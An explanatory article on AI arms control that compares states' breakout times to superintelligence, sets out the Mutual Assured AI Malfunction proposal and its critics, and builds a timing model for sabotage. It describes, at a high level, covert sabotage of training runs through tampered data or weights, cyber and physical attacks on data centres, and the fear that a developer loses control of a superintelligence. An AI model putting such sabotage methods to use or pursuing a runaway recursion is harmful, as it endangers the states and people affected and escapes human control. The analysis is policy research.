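# Sabotage threats as a substitute for equal AI breakout times

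## Breakout time and why unequal breakout times trouble an AI agreement

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to abandon an agreement's limits, to reach the capability the agreement exists to prevent. In nuclear diplomacy, that capability is usually enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium stocks to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In an AI agreement, the capability would be a decisive one, most likely superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

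A long breakout time helps the other parties only if they notice the breakout. Detection time is the time from the start of a breakout until they recognise it with enough confidence to act. The breakout margin is the breakout time minus the detection time, which is the warning that other states have left. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a similar division in a US assessment of how to verify the START treaty on long-range nuclear arms. The assessment separated collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having a countermeasure ready in time. A few hidden missiles would barely have changed the nuclear balance, so states could judge whether a violation mattered. With superintelligence, they may not be able to risk even one breakout. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone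 Dies*, starts from the premise that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

Suppose that two states sign the same agreement, but the leader has a breakout time of six months and the slower state has one of twenty-four. Each would take four months to be sure that the other was breaking out. The leader would then have a margin of twenty months to respond before the slower state finished, while the slower state would have only two months to respond to the leader.

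The usual answer to cheating is to restart one's own programme, but this makes the imbalance worse. If the slower state cheats, the leader notices in month 4, restarts, and finishes in month 10, more than a year ahead of the cheat. If the leader cheats, the slower state also restarts in month 4 but finishes in month 28, twenty-two months after the leader reached the decisive capability. Whether the slower state could accept that depends on its tolerable lag, the longest it would accept being behind a rival that has the decisive capability. For many states the tolerable lag may be close to zero.

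In a starker case from Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers, a follower that begins six months behind cheats throughout a 36-month pause, while the leader complies until the pause expires. The follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, but the leader, once it restarts, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, in month 39.6. Gan offers the figures as an illustration, and this result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at equal capability. If the true ratio is close to that, the threat to restart protects the leader very well but gives the slower state almost no protection.

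The time a cheating follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level also shrinks while everyone complies. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so this time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Detection may also get harder over the same period. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how states could verify and enforce AI agreements, points out that algorithmic progress reduces the computation a dangerous system requires, and that better hardware lets a given amount of computation fit into smaller facilities, which are harder for inspectors to find.

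### Why breakout times differ, and by how much

A state's breakout time depends on the resources it has on the day it leaves the agreement. Chips matter most, because they run the experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that help to design those experiments. Chip fabrication determines how quickly a state can add more. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still depends on 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its American competitor Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) in 2026, a gap that should narrow to 11 times in 2028. Talented researchers tend to go where the chips are. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), notes that many Chinese researchers work in American laboratories partly because they get far more computing power there. Algorithms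 are the least secure of these assets. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, copying algorithmic secrets, or training its own systems on the outputs of American ones.

The clearest recent measurement of the gap in chips comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power its buildings could supply to servers, and then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled them. They estimate that the campus has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the common unit in such comparisons. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about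 14 times as much computing power. The 90 percent interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they examined in depth are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's data page for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028.

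For the two countries as a whole, the ratio is somewhat smaller. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so these figures are not ratios of breakout times. Parrack guesses that one leading American lab, with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Gan similarly assumes that quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace of research. By that rule, the full ninefold advantage would roughly triple the speed of research if the United States could pool it. The United States also has a head start in finished models, which Wang puts at six to nine months and Parrack at a few months. The difference in breakout times is therefore probably smaller than the computing gap suggests, but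 larger than the few months that separate today's models.

### What a state fears from a faster rival

A lead of this kind is worrying because it might end in superintelligence. It would be tolerable if it meant only richer companies or better software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two ways in which a rival's bid for superintelligence could endanger everyone else. The rival might lose control of the system it builds, and the harm would spread beyond its borders. Or it might succeed, and hold a weapon, or a means of inventing weapons, that nobody else could counter.

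The second outcome is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist effectively. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from lesser forms of dominance that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as having a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would have to eliminate its rivals' ability to retaliate. AI might let it track nuclear submarines through a "transparent ocean", locate every mobile missile launcher, or build an effective missile defence.

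Loss of control is a separate fear because it does not depend on the rival's intentions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard it as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence in the near term. A slower state that shared this view would want to stop even a friendly frontrunner, and would not be reassured by a promise not to abuse the technology.

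Both fears would be milder if a lead of a few months always meant the same gap in capability. But the gap might grow because of what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems research and build their successors, each generation working faster than the last. Gan's model includes a gentler feedback of this sort. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the leader needs about fifteen months for the first half of the scale and about three for the second. In the model, a rival that stays exactly six months behind trails by about a tenth of the scale in month 6 and about seven tenths in month 18, when the leader finishes. How long a real recursion would take is much disputed, and its length would greatly affect whether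 anyone could interrupt it.

Some scholars doubt that any of this could yield a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite work by Coates, by Mitre and colleagues, and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani. The main obstacle is nuclear retaliation. A state seeking dominance would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below the level it considers disastrous, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Submarines, mobile launchers and bombers would all have to become vulnerable, and even a few surviving warheads could defeat the plan. This objection is serious, and nobody can settle it on present knowledge. But it concerns what the leader could do with superintelligence, whereas an agreement depends on what the slower state believes. As Patell and Guest note, a government that thinks a rival's AI threatens its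 survival may run extreme risks to stop it, even if the threat turns out to be technically impossible. They add that uncertainty can also help, since a government that only half believes in the danger is easier to reassure. Doubts about military dominance also don't address the fear of a loss of control.

### Two remedies

Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty scrapped existing warships. If the country with more data centres and factories dismantled more of them, breakout times would also become more equal.

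Making breakout times equal by speeding up the slower state removes that state's disadvantage but leaves both sides more exposed to surprise. In the invented example, if both states have a breakout time of twenty-four months, a cheated state finishes only four months after the cheater (the detection time) and has twenty months of warning. If the slower state catches up so that both have six months, the lag is still four months but the warning falls to two. Gan finds the same effect in the model of the pause. A follower that has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind reaches the frozen frontier in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

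Levelling down is safer but harder for the United States to accept. Parrack regards computing power, more than the few months' lead in research, as the real American advantage over China, and levelling down would require the United States to give that up. Washington is already wary of restraint. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But an agreement that preserves the gap would be hard for China to sign. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

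The other remedy leaves the gap in breakout times unchanged but lets the slower state stop the leader by threatening to sabotage any breakout before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher list precedents for this kind of sabotage: the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, the US–Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

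Sabotage threats are attractive in this example because they make the outcome depend on the slower state's response time instead of its twenty-four-month breakout time. The response time is how long the state needs, once warned, to decide on sabotage and carry it out. If this is shorter than the leader's breakout margin of two months, the slower state can in principle interrupt the breakout, however far behind it is in chips or talent. The leader also keeps its data centres, provided that it leaves them open to attack.

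Threats of this kind can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening a penalty beyond failure itself. A threat to corrupt a training run or wreck a data centre is mostly denial, because it is meant to convince the leader that a breakout would not lead to superintelligence. A threat to answer a breakout with a trade embargo, or with strikes on unrelated targets, would be punishment.

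If the leader breaks out anyway and the slower state carries out its threat, deterrence has failed and the sabotage becomes a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining power later rather than to answer an attack under way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A leader considering a breakout might expect its rival to hold back too, and a slower state considering an agreement has to ask whether it really would strike, in time and hard enough to matter. Under what conditions, then, can a threat of sabotage stand in for equal breakout times?

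## The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a regime in which states do not bid for dominance in AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM is the deterrence part of a wider strategy that also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make national economies and chip supplies more competitive.

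The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal was written with a rival plan in mind. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Hendrycks objected to such a project in a Lawfare podcast with Kevin Frazier, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He argued that the United States could not count on a substantial lead and could not hide the attempt, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished.

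### Why a bid for monopoly should fail

The argument for MAIM begins with two fears, that a frontrunner might lose control of a superintelligence or use it to dominate everyone else. Promises would do little to ease these fears, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its intentions were peaceful. A rival whose models were only a few months behind could not relax either. Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that learns to automate their work. It might then run 100,000 copies of a world-class researcher, each at a hundred times human speed, and competitors who had kept pace until then might never catch up.

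For Hendrycks and Khoja, a bid for total dominance is therefore an act of aggression, and sabotaging it is self-defence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A leading state that regarded its project as commercial or scientific would probably agree with Rehman and see sabotage as an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as security officials come to understand the stakes.

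Rivals also have the means to act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to steal their secrets, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fixing these weaknesses would be slow and would set back a developer's research.

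A leading state that understood this would expect to spend a fortune and then lose the project before it was finished, so it would be better off not starting. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states could reach this conclusion without a treaty, as long as each recognised that the others had the motive and the means to sabotage its project. They hope for a stalemate in which nobody builds superintelligence alone. Hendrycks does not expect this to last forever. He told Frazier that states might one day permit an intelligence recursion on more agreeable terms, with shared benefits or some form of multilateral control.

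### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe measures that a state can take in a conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes one with five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack and broader hostilities. It uses the term "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, whether by software or missile.

A state uses espionage to learn how far its rival has got and which machines, people or suppliers it could attack later. Spying sends almost no signal, because spies try to go unnoticed and governments already routinely watch one another's technology. Hendrycks thinks China could follow the work of the main American laboratories through a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging software they use, or by pressuring researchers with family in China. He wants the United States to spy more on foreign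 projects in return.

In covert sabotage, the state interferes with the project but hides its role. A blackmailed insider might alter the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. Because training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, the developers may never discover the sabotage. The saboteur gains time with little harm to its diplomatic relations, but a leader that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could prove who was responsible. That is reasonable for the threat in general, but a particular attack can serve as a warning only if the victim discovers it.

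In an overt cyberattack, the attacker lets the victim see that the damage was deliberate. It might shut down a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. This interrupts the work and shows the victim that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow. Hendrycks would like states to prepare such attacks so that they have an alternative to missiles.

A physical attack destroys the equipment itself and shows that the attacker will risk a war over the project. Hendrycks considers such strikes extremely escalatory and "pretty needless" while easier methods exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the easier methods will keep working, because a large state-backed project would plausibly have much better security than today's companies. If the project could resist hackers and other saboteurs, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles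 alone, which they regard as dangerously unstable.

Broader hostilities extend the conflict beyond AI. The slower state might threaten the leader's other assets, or make the conventional and nuclear threats that great powers already use against each other. Until this point the attacker has relied on denial, but now it also threatens punishment and signals that it believes its survival is at stake.

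Hendrycks and Khoja see the ladder as both a means of communication and a plan of attack. A state that starts with mild interference and escalates shows growing alarm and a readiness to go further, even if it has never announced an exact red line (a threshold whose crossing triggers a response). By reserving the heaviest sabotage for the riskiest activities, above all an intelligence recursion, it could push a determined rival towards safer methods. A rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, which would make stronger measures easier for other states to justify.

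But all of this takes time. With only two months of warning, the slower state in the earlier example might have to skip the gentler rungs and start with the kind of attack the ladder is meant to avoid.

### Making the threat safer

Without preparation, states might strike too early, hit the wrong buildings, or mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, so that each knows what the others would do and can recognise a limited attack. Critics dispute whether states could draw usable red lines, and Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), disputes whether they could observe one another well enough to enforce them.

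*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance" in the Cold War, when nuclear planners turned from targeting each other's cities to targeting military bases. The same reasoning applies to power plants, since an attack on one that also serves a city would do far more harm than an attack on one that serves only a data centre. Remote sites make an attack less destructive and the threat of one more believable, because a government is more likely to order a strike that kills few people.

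States would also need to distinguish projects that could lead to superintelligence from data centres that run chatbots and other everyday services. Otherwise a nervous government might attack both. Inspections could help, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, to protect the owner's secrets. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Another suggestion is a joint off-switch that would let several governments halt a project without attacking it.

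The most unusual request is that states not harden their AI facilities, networks and supply chains against sabotage. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja state the request more loosely, asking states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

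They also distinguish a minimal MAIM, which needs no new treaty, from more stable versions with verification and enforcement. They think the minimal version would come first and lead to the others. The prospect of sabotage would give governments a strong reason to open their data centres to inspectors, which they will not hurry to do otherwise.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks told Frazier that he meant the comparison loosely, to point to a shared vulnerability of the kind that also exists in power grids and financial systems. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterwards, so each side protects its retaliatory weapons, for example by putting them in submarines, and leaves its cities exposed. MAIM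 instead deters a rival from developing an AI system, and because the response has to come before the rival finishes, the project itself has to stay exposed.

Because of this difference, Michael Mazarr of RAND complains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace came from the futility of striking first, since the victim could always strike back, whereas MAIM makes the first strike the normal means of enforcement. In an earlier commentary, he and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and neither could tell when the critical moment had come.

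His alternative reverses almost every part of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also disperse, conceal and harden their own programmes, so that an attacker would gain little by breaking the promise. Both countries would keep a wide range of means to retaliate.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had answered a related criticism from the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had argued that MAIM lacked MAD's reliable retaliation and clear attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong standard. Under MAIM, they argue, a state disables a project that it sees as a threat, whether or not anyone has attacked that state, so it does not need a force that could survive a first strike. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM would have to hold for only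 some years, until states could move to an arrangement that they could verify better, whereas MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century.

This is a good answer to Wildeford and Delaney, but it does not fully address Mazarr's worry about haste. A nuclear power that is unsure whether it is under attack can usually wait, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate later. But a slower state that is unsure whether a breakout has begun has a reason to act early, because it may lose the ability to intervene once the leader finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create this pressure, with or without MAIM, and that a clear escalation ladder and inspections would reduce it.

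They are right if a decisive advantage could arrive suddenly. Mazarr does not think it could, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no one would gain complete dominance at any single moment. The disagreement is largely about speed. If progress accelerated as sharply as it does in Gan's model, a slower state would have good reason to feel hurried.

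### Is MAIM already in force?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers already live under MAIM, because each could sabotage the others' projects and would do so if sufficiently alarmed. It recommends that they preserve this situation and make it safer. Hendrycks and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether MAIM already exists. They write in their abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in their answers to common questions they write only that it may soon exist. Hendrycks was more cautious still in the podcast, where he said he was describing where the world might be later and not how China was thinking at the time.

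Even if the leading state's project is vulnerable, the threat of sabotage deters only if that state expects an attack and the slower state cares enough to prepare one. There is little evidence of either. Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sense that strategic defeat is approaching. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that states would launch a preventive war over AI. They argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

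Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think a government might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's best systems were rapidly improving themselves. The United States took such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands will prepare for sabotage in any case, because their job is to spy on rivals' technology and plan to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. States may therefore already be able to carry out MAIM, but they mostly lack the shared expectation that would make it a deterrent.

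This makes the recommendation more demanding than it first appears. If MAIM is not already in force, states have to do more than avoid upsetting it. Someone has to establish it by making threats that rivals believe and persuading the leading state to stay vulnerable. One can also accept much of the description and reject the advice. Mazarr grants that states might be tempted to sabotage each other if they feared a sudden loss of power, and partly for that reason he wants them to harden their programmes.

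### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2023

The idea of stopping AI projects by force is older than MAIM. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an article for TIME in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He considered the pause far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a record of every AI chip sold, and a limit on training computation that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

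He added that they should do so even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He was prepared to accept some risk that the other side would launch a nuclear strike, but he did not propose launching one, although some readers thought he had. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for attacking a state that had not signed the agreement.

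Yudkowsky envisioned an alliance that would enforce one rule on everyone, including its own members. Hendrycks and colleagues describe rivals who police one another and can take several steps before resorting to bombing. Yudkowsky would also forbid superintelligence even if every government wanted it, because he expects it to kill everyone if built under present conditions. Under MAIM, a project can go ahead as long as no rival able to sabotage it objects.

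They also differ on how clear the threats should be. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to declare well in advance what they would attack, because he blames both world wars on a lack of such clarity. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss their red lines, but they see some value in ambiguity. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

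### What this means for unequal breakout times

Unlike MAIM, a worldwide cap on computation, such as the one Yudkowsky proposed, would lengthen the leader's breakout time and probably bring it closer to everyone else's. Under MAIM, the leader may even extend its lead in ordinary AI, as long as its rivals can still sabotage any serious attempt at superintelligence. Hendrycks expects states to keep competing in robotics, chipmaking and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals after neither could hope for a nuclear monopoly.

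The slower state therefore needs the ability to do damage. A country with hardly any AI industry could hold the leader back if it had skilled hackers, well-placed agents or long-range missiles, but MAIM would give little protection to a country only slightly behind in AI if it could not reach the leader's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja use Russia as an example. Its domestic AI programme is weak, and they suspect that it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

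The word "mutual" fits less well when breakout times differ widely. A leader that can answer a breakout by restarting its own programme needs a sabotage threat much less than the slower state does, and it gives up more by staying vulnerable to sabotage. It would need other reasons to accept MAIM, such as a wish to avoid war, fear of losing control of a superintelligence, or something the slower state offers in exchange.

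A single successful attack would also close little of the gap. Suppose the leader in the earlier example breaks out, and the slower state restarts its own programme in month 4 and sets the leader back by three months. The leader then finishes in month 9 instead of month 6, but the slower state still doesn't finish until month 28. To avoid falling behind a superintelligent rival, the slower state would have to keep the leader's project disabled for another nineteen months, or until the leader agreed to stop.

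## Whether sabotage can arrive before the breakout is complete

A threat of sabotage can replace equal breakout times only if the attack comes early enough and delays the leader long enough. A simple timing model, made for this reference as an illustration, combines these two requirements. Let $B_L$ be the leader's breakout time, $B_F$ the breakout time of the slower state (the follower), and $g$ the follower's tolerable lag. Let $d$ be the detection time, $r$ the response time, and $D$ the total delay that sabotage causes the leader. All of these are in months, and time is counted from the start of the leader's breakout.

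### A timing model

Without sabotage, the leader finishes in month $B_L$. The slower state recognises the breakout in month $d$, starts its own sprint at once, and finishes in month $d + B_F$. It therefore finishes behind the leader by

$$d + B_F - B_L$$

and it can tolerate the agreement only if this lag is no greater than $g$. If the two breakout times are equal, they cancel out and the lag shrinks to $d$, the time the slower state took to notice.

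If the breakout times are unequal, sabotage has to make up the difference. The first attack lands in month $d + r$, and it has to land before the leader finishes:

$$d + r < B_L$$

In other words, the response time must be shorter than the breakout margin. The attacks must also delay the leader until the remaining lag is tolerable:

$$D \geq d + B_F - B_L - g$$

Suppose that the leader's breakout time is 6 months and the slower state's is 18. Detection takes 2 months, the response takes another 2, and the slower state could tolerate a lag of 3. If it starts its own breakout on detection, it would finish in month 20 without sabotage, 14 months after the leader, so sabotage must delay the leader by at least 11 months. The first attack lands in month 4, 2 months before the leader would finish. If each successful attack delays the leader by 4 months, the slower state needs three. The leader then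 finishes in month 18, 2 months ahead of the slower state.

Each of the three attacks also has a deadline. After the first, the leader would finish in month 10, so the second must succeed before then, and the third must succeed before month 14. A slower state that had prepared only one attack would still finish 10 months behind the leader.

Now suppose the leader's breakout time is only 3 months. The first attack comes in month 4, a month after the leader has reached the decisive capability, so it is too late to delay the breakout. The table shows how the result changes with the leader's breakout time when the other figures stay the same.

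| Leader's breakout time (months) | Time left when the first attack lands | Lag without sabotage | Delay needed | Successful attacks needed, at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None (one month late) | 17 | 14 | No number is enough |
| 6 | 2 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 18 (equal) | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each month added to the leader's breakout time gives the saboteur another month to act and shortens the delay it has to cause by a month. This is the main reason to combine sabotage threats with compute caps. Detecting a breakout a month sooner helps in the same two ways. Responding faster helps the attack arrive in time but doesn't shorten the delay the saboteur has to cause.

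Every term in the model is a known number, but neither side would know any of them well. If the slower state thought there was a one-in-four chance that the leader could finish in 3 months instead of 6, it would have to expect its threat to fail a quarter of the time, no matter how skilled its saboteurs were. Deterrence, however, depends on the leader's own estimates. If the leader believed its rival would need 5 months to respond, it would expect to finish a month before the first attack.

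Repeated attacks would also probably lose their effect, since the leader would repair the weakness each one exploited. If each attack delayed the leader half as long as the one before, the total delay would be 4 months, then 6, then 7, and would never reach 8, let alone 11. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question about such a regime.

Sabotage might also slow a project continuously instead of causing a series of setbacks. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both countries, but Abecassis had yet to see them halt development. In the worked example, the leader has 2 months of work left when the sabotage begins in month 4. To keep the leader from finishing before month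 17, the sabotage would have to stretch that work over 13 months, cutting the leader's pace by about 85 percent.

Finally, in the model, the slower state sprints towards superintelligence as soon as it detects a breakout, which is itself a breach of the agreement. If the alarm was false, the slower state becomes the first to cheat. Even if the alarm was right, sprinting while sabotaging the other side would look like a bid for dominance. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Oscar Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He expects Washington would be more willing to negotiate if China held back its own projects as well as sabotaging American ones.

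However, a slower state that holds back never catches up, so it has to keep the leader's project disabled until the leader gives in. The same is true of a state that mainly fears a loss of control, because finishing 2 months behind an uncontrollable superintelligence is no better for it than finishing 14 months behind.

### How long a recursion would take

If states reserve their heaviest sabotage for an intelligence recursion, the leader can do anything short of one without facing that sabotage, and its breakout time could be little more than the length of the recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. He gives no figure, though Hendrycks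 and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks.

With a detection time of 2 months, a recursion that lasted weeks would be over before anyone recognised it, so even an instant response would come too late. A recursion lasting "months to years" may still be too short, because in the example the threat fails at 3 months and has a chance at 6. Delaney adds that a very slow takeoff would cause less trouble, since the leader might never gain a decisive advantage. In the model, that would raise the tolerable lag and reduce the delay that sabotage has to cause. Sabotage threats are therefore most useful against a takeoff that is dangerously fast but can still be interrupted.

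New evidence on the speed of takeoff came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was accelerating research at the company Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, computing use and staffing, along with surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence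 that the team considered most informative.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' labour, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess for today's speedup in labour is ten times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

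The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 percent. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both forecasts came true, the two milestones would be only months apart. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

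Neither forecast settles how long a recursion would last, because AI could take over research soon and still improve itself slowly. The duration depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from September 2026, explains that software could improve quickly because developers can use an improved system for further research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

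Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that the loop would keep accelerating. Researchers have already doubled the pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck. But the shortage could still come later, and Davidson considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable. Even without runaway acceleration, full automation would make progress two to three times as fast. A leader three years of ordinary progress away from a decisive capability would then need twelve to eighteen months, and a rival with the response time in the example could act well before the leader got there.

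Earlier estimates were mostly slower. In *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence took about a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace, which would stretch that year to about a year and a half. The same month, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. The median probability was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among skilled generalists. Both estimates predate METR's findings at Anthropic, so they deserve less weight now.

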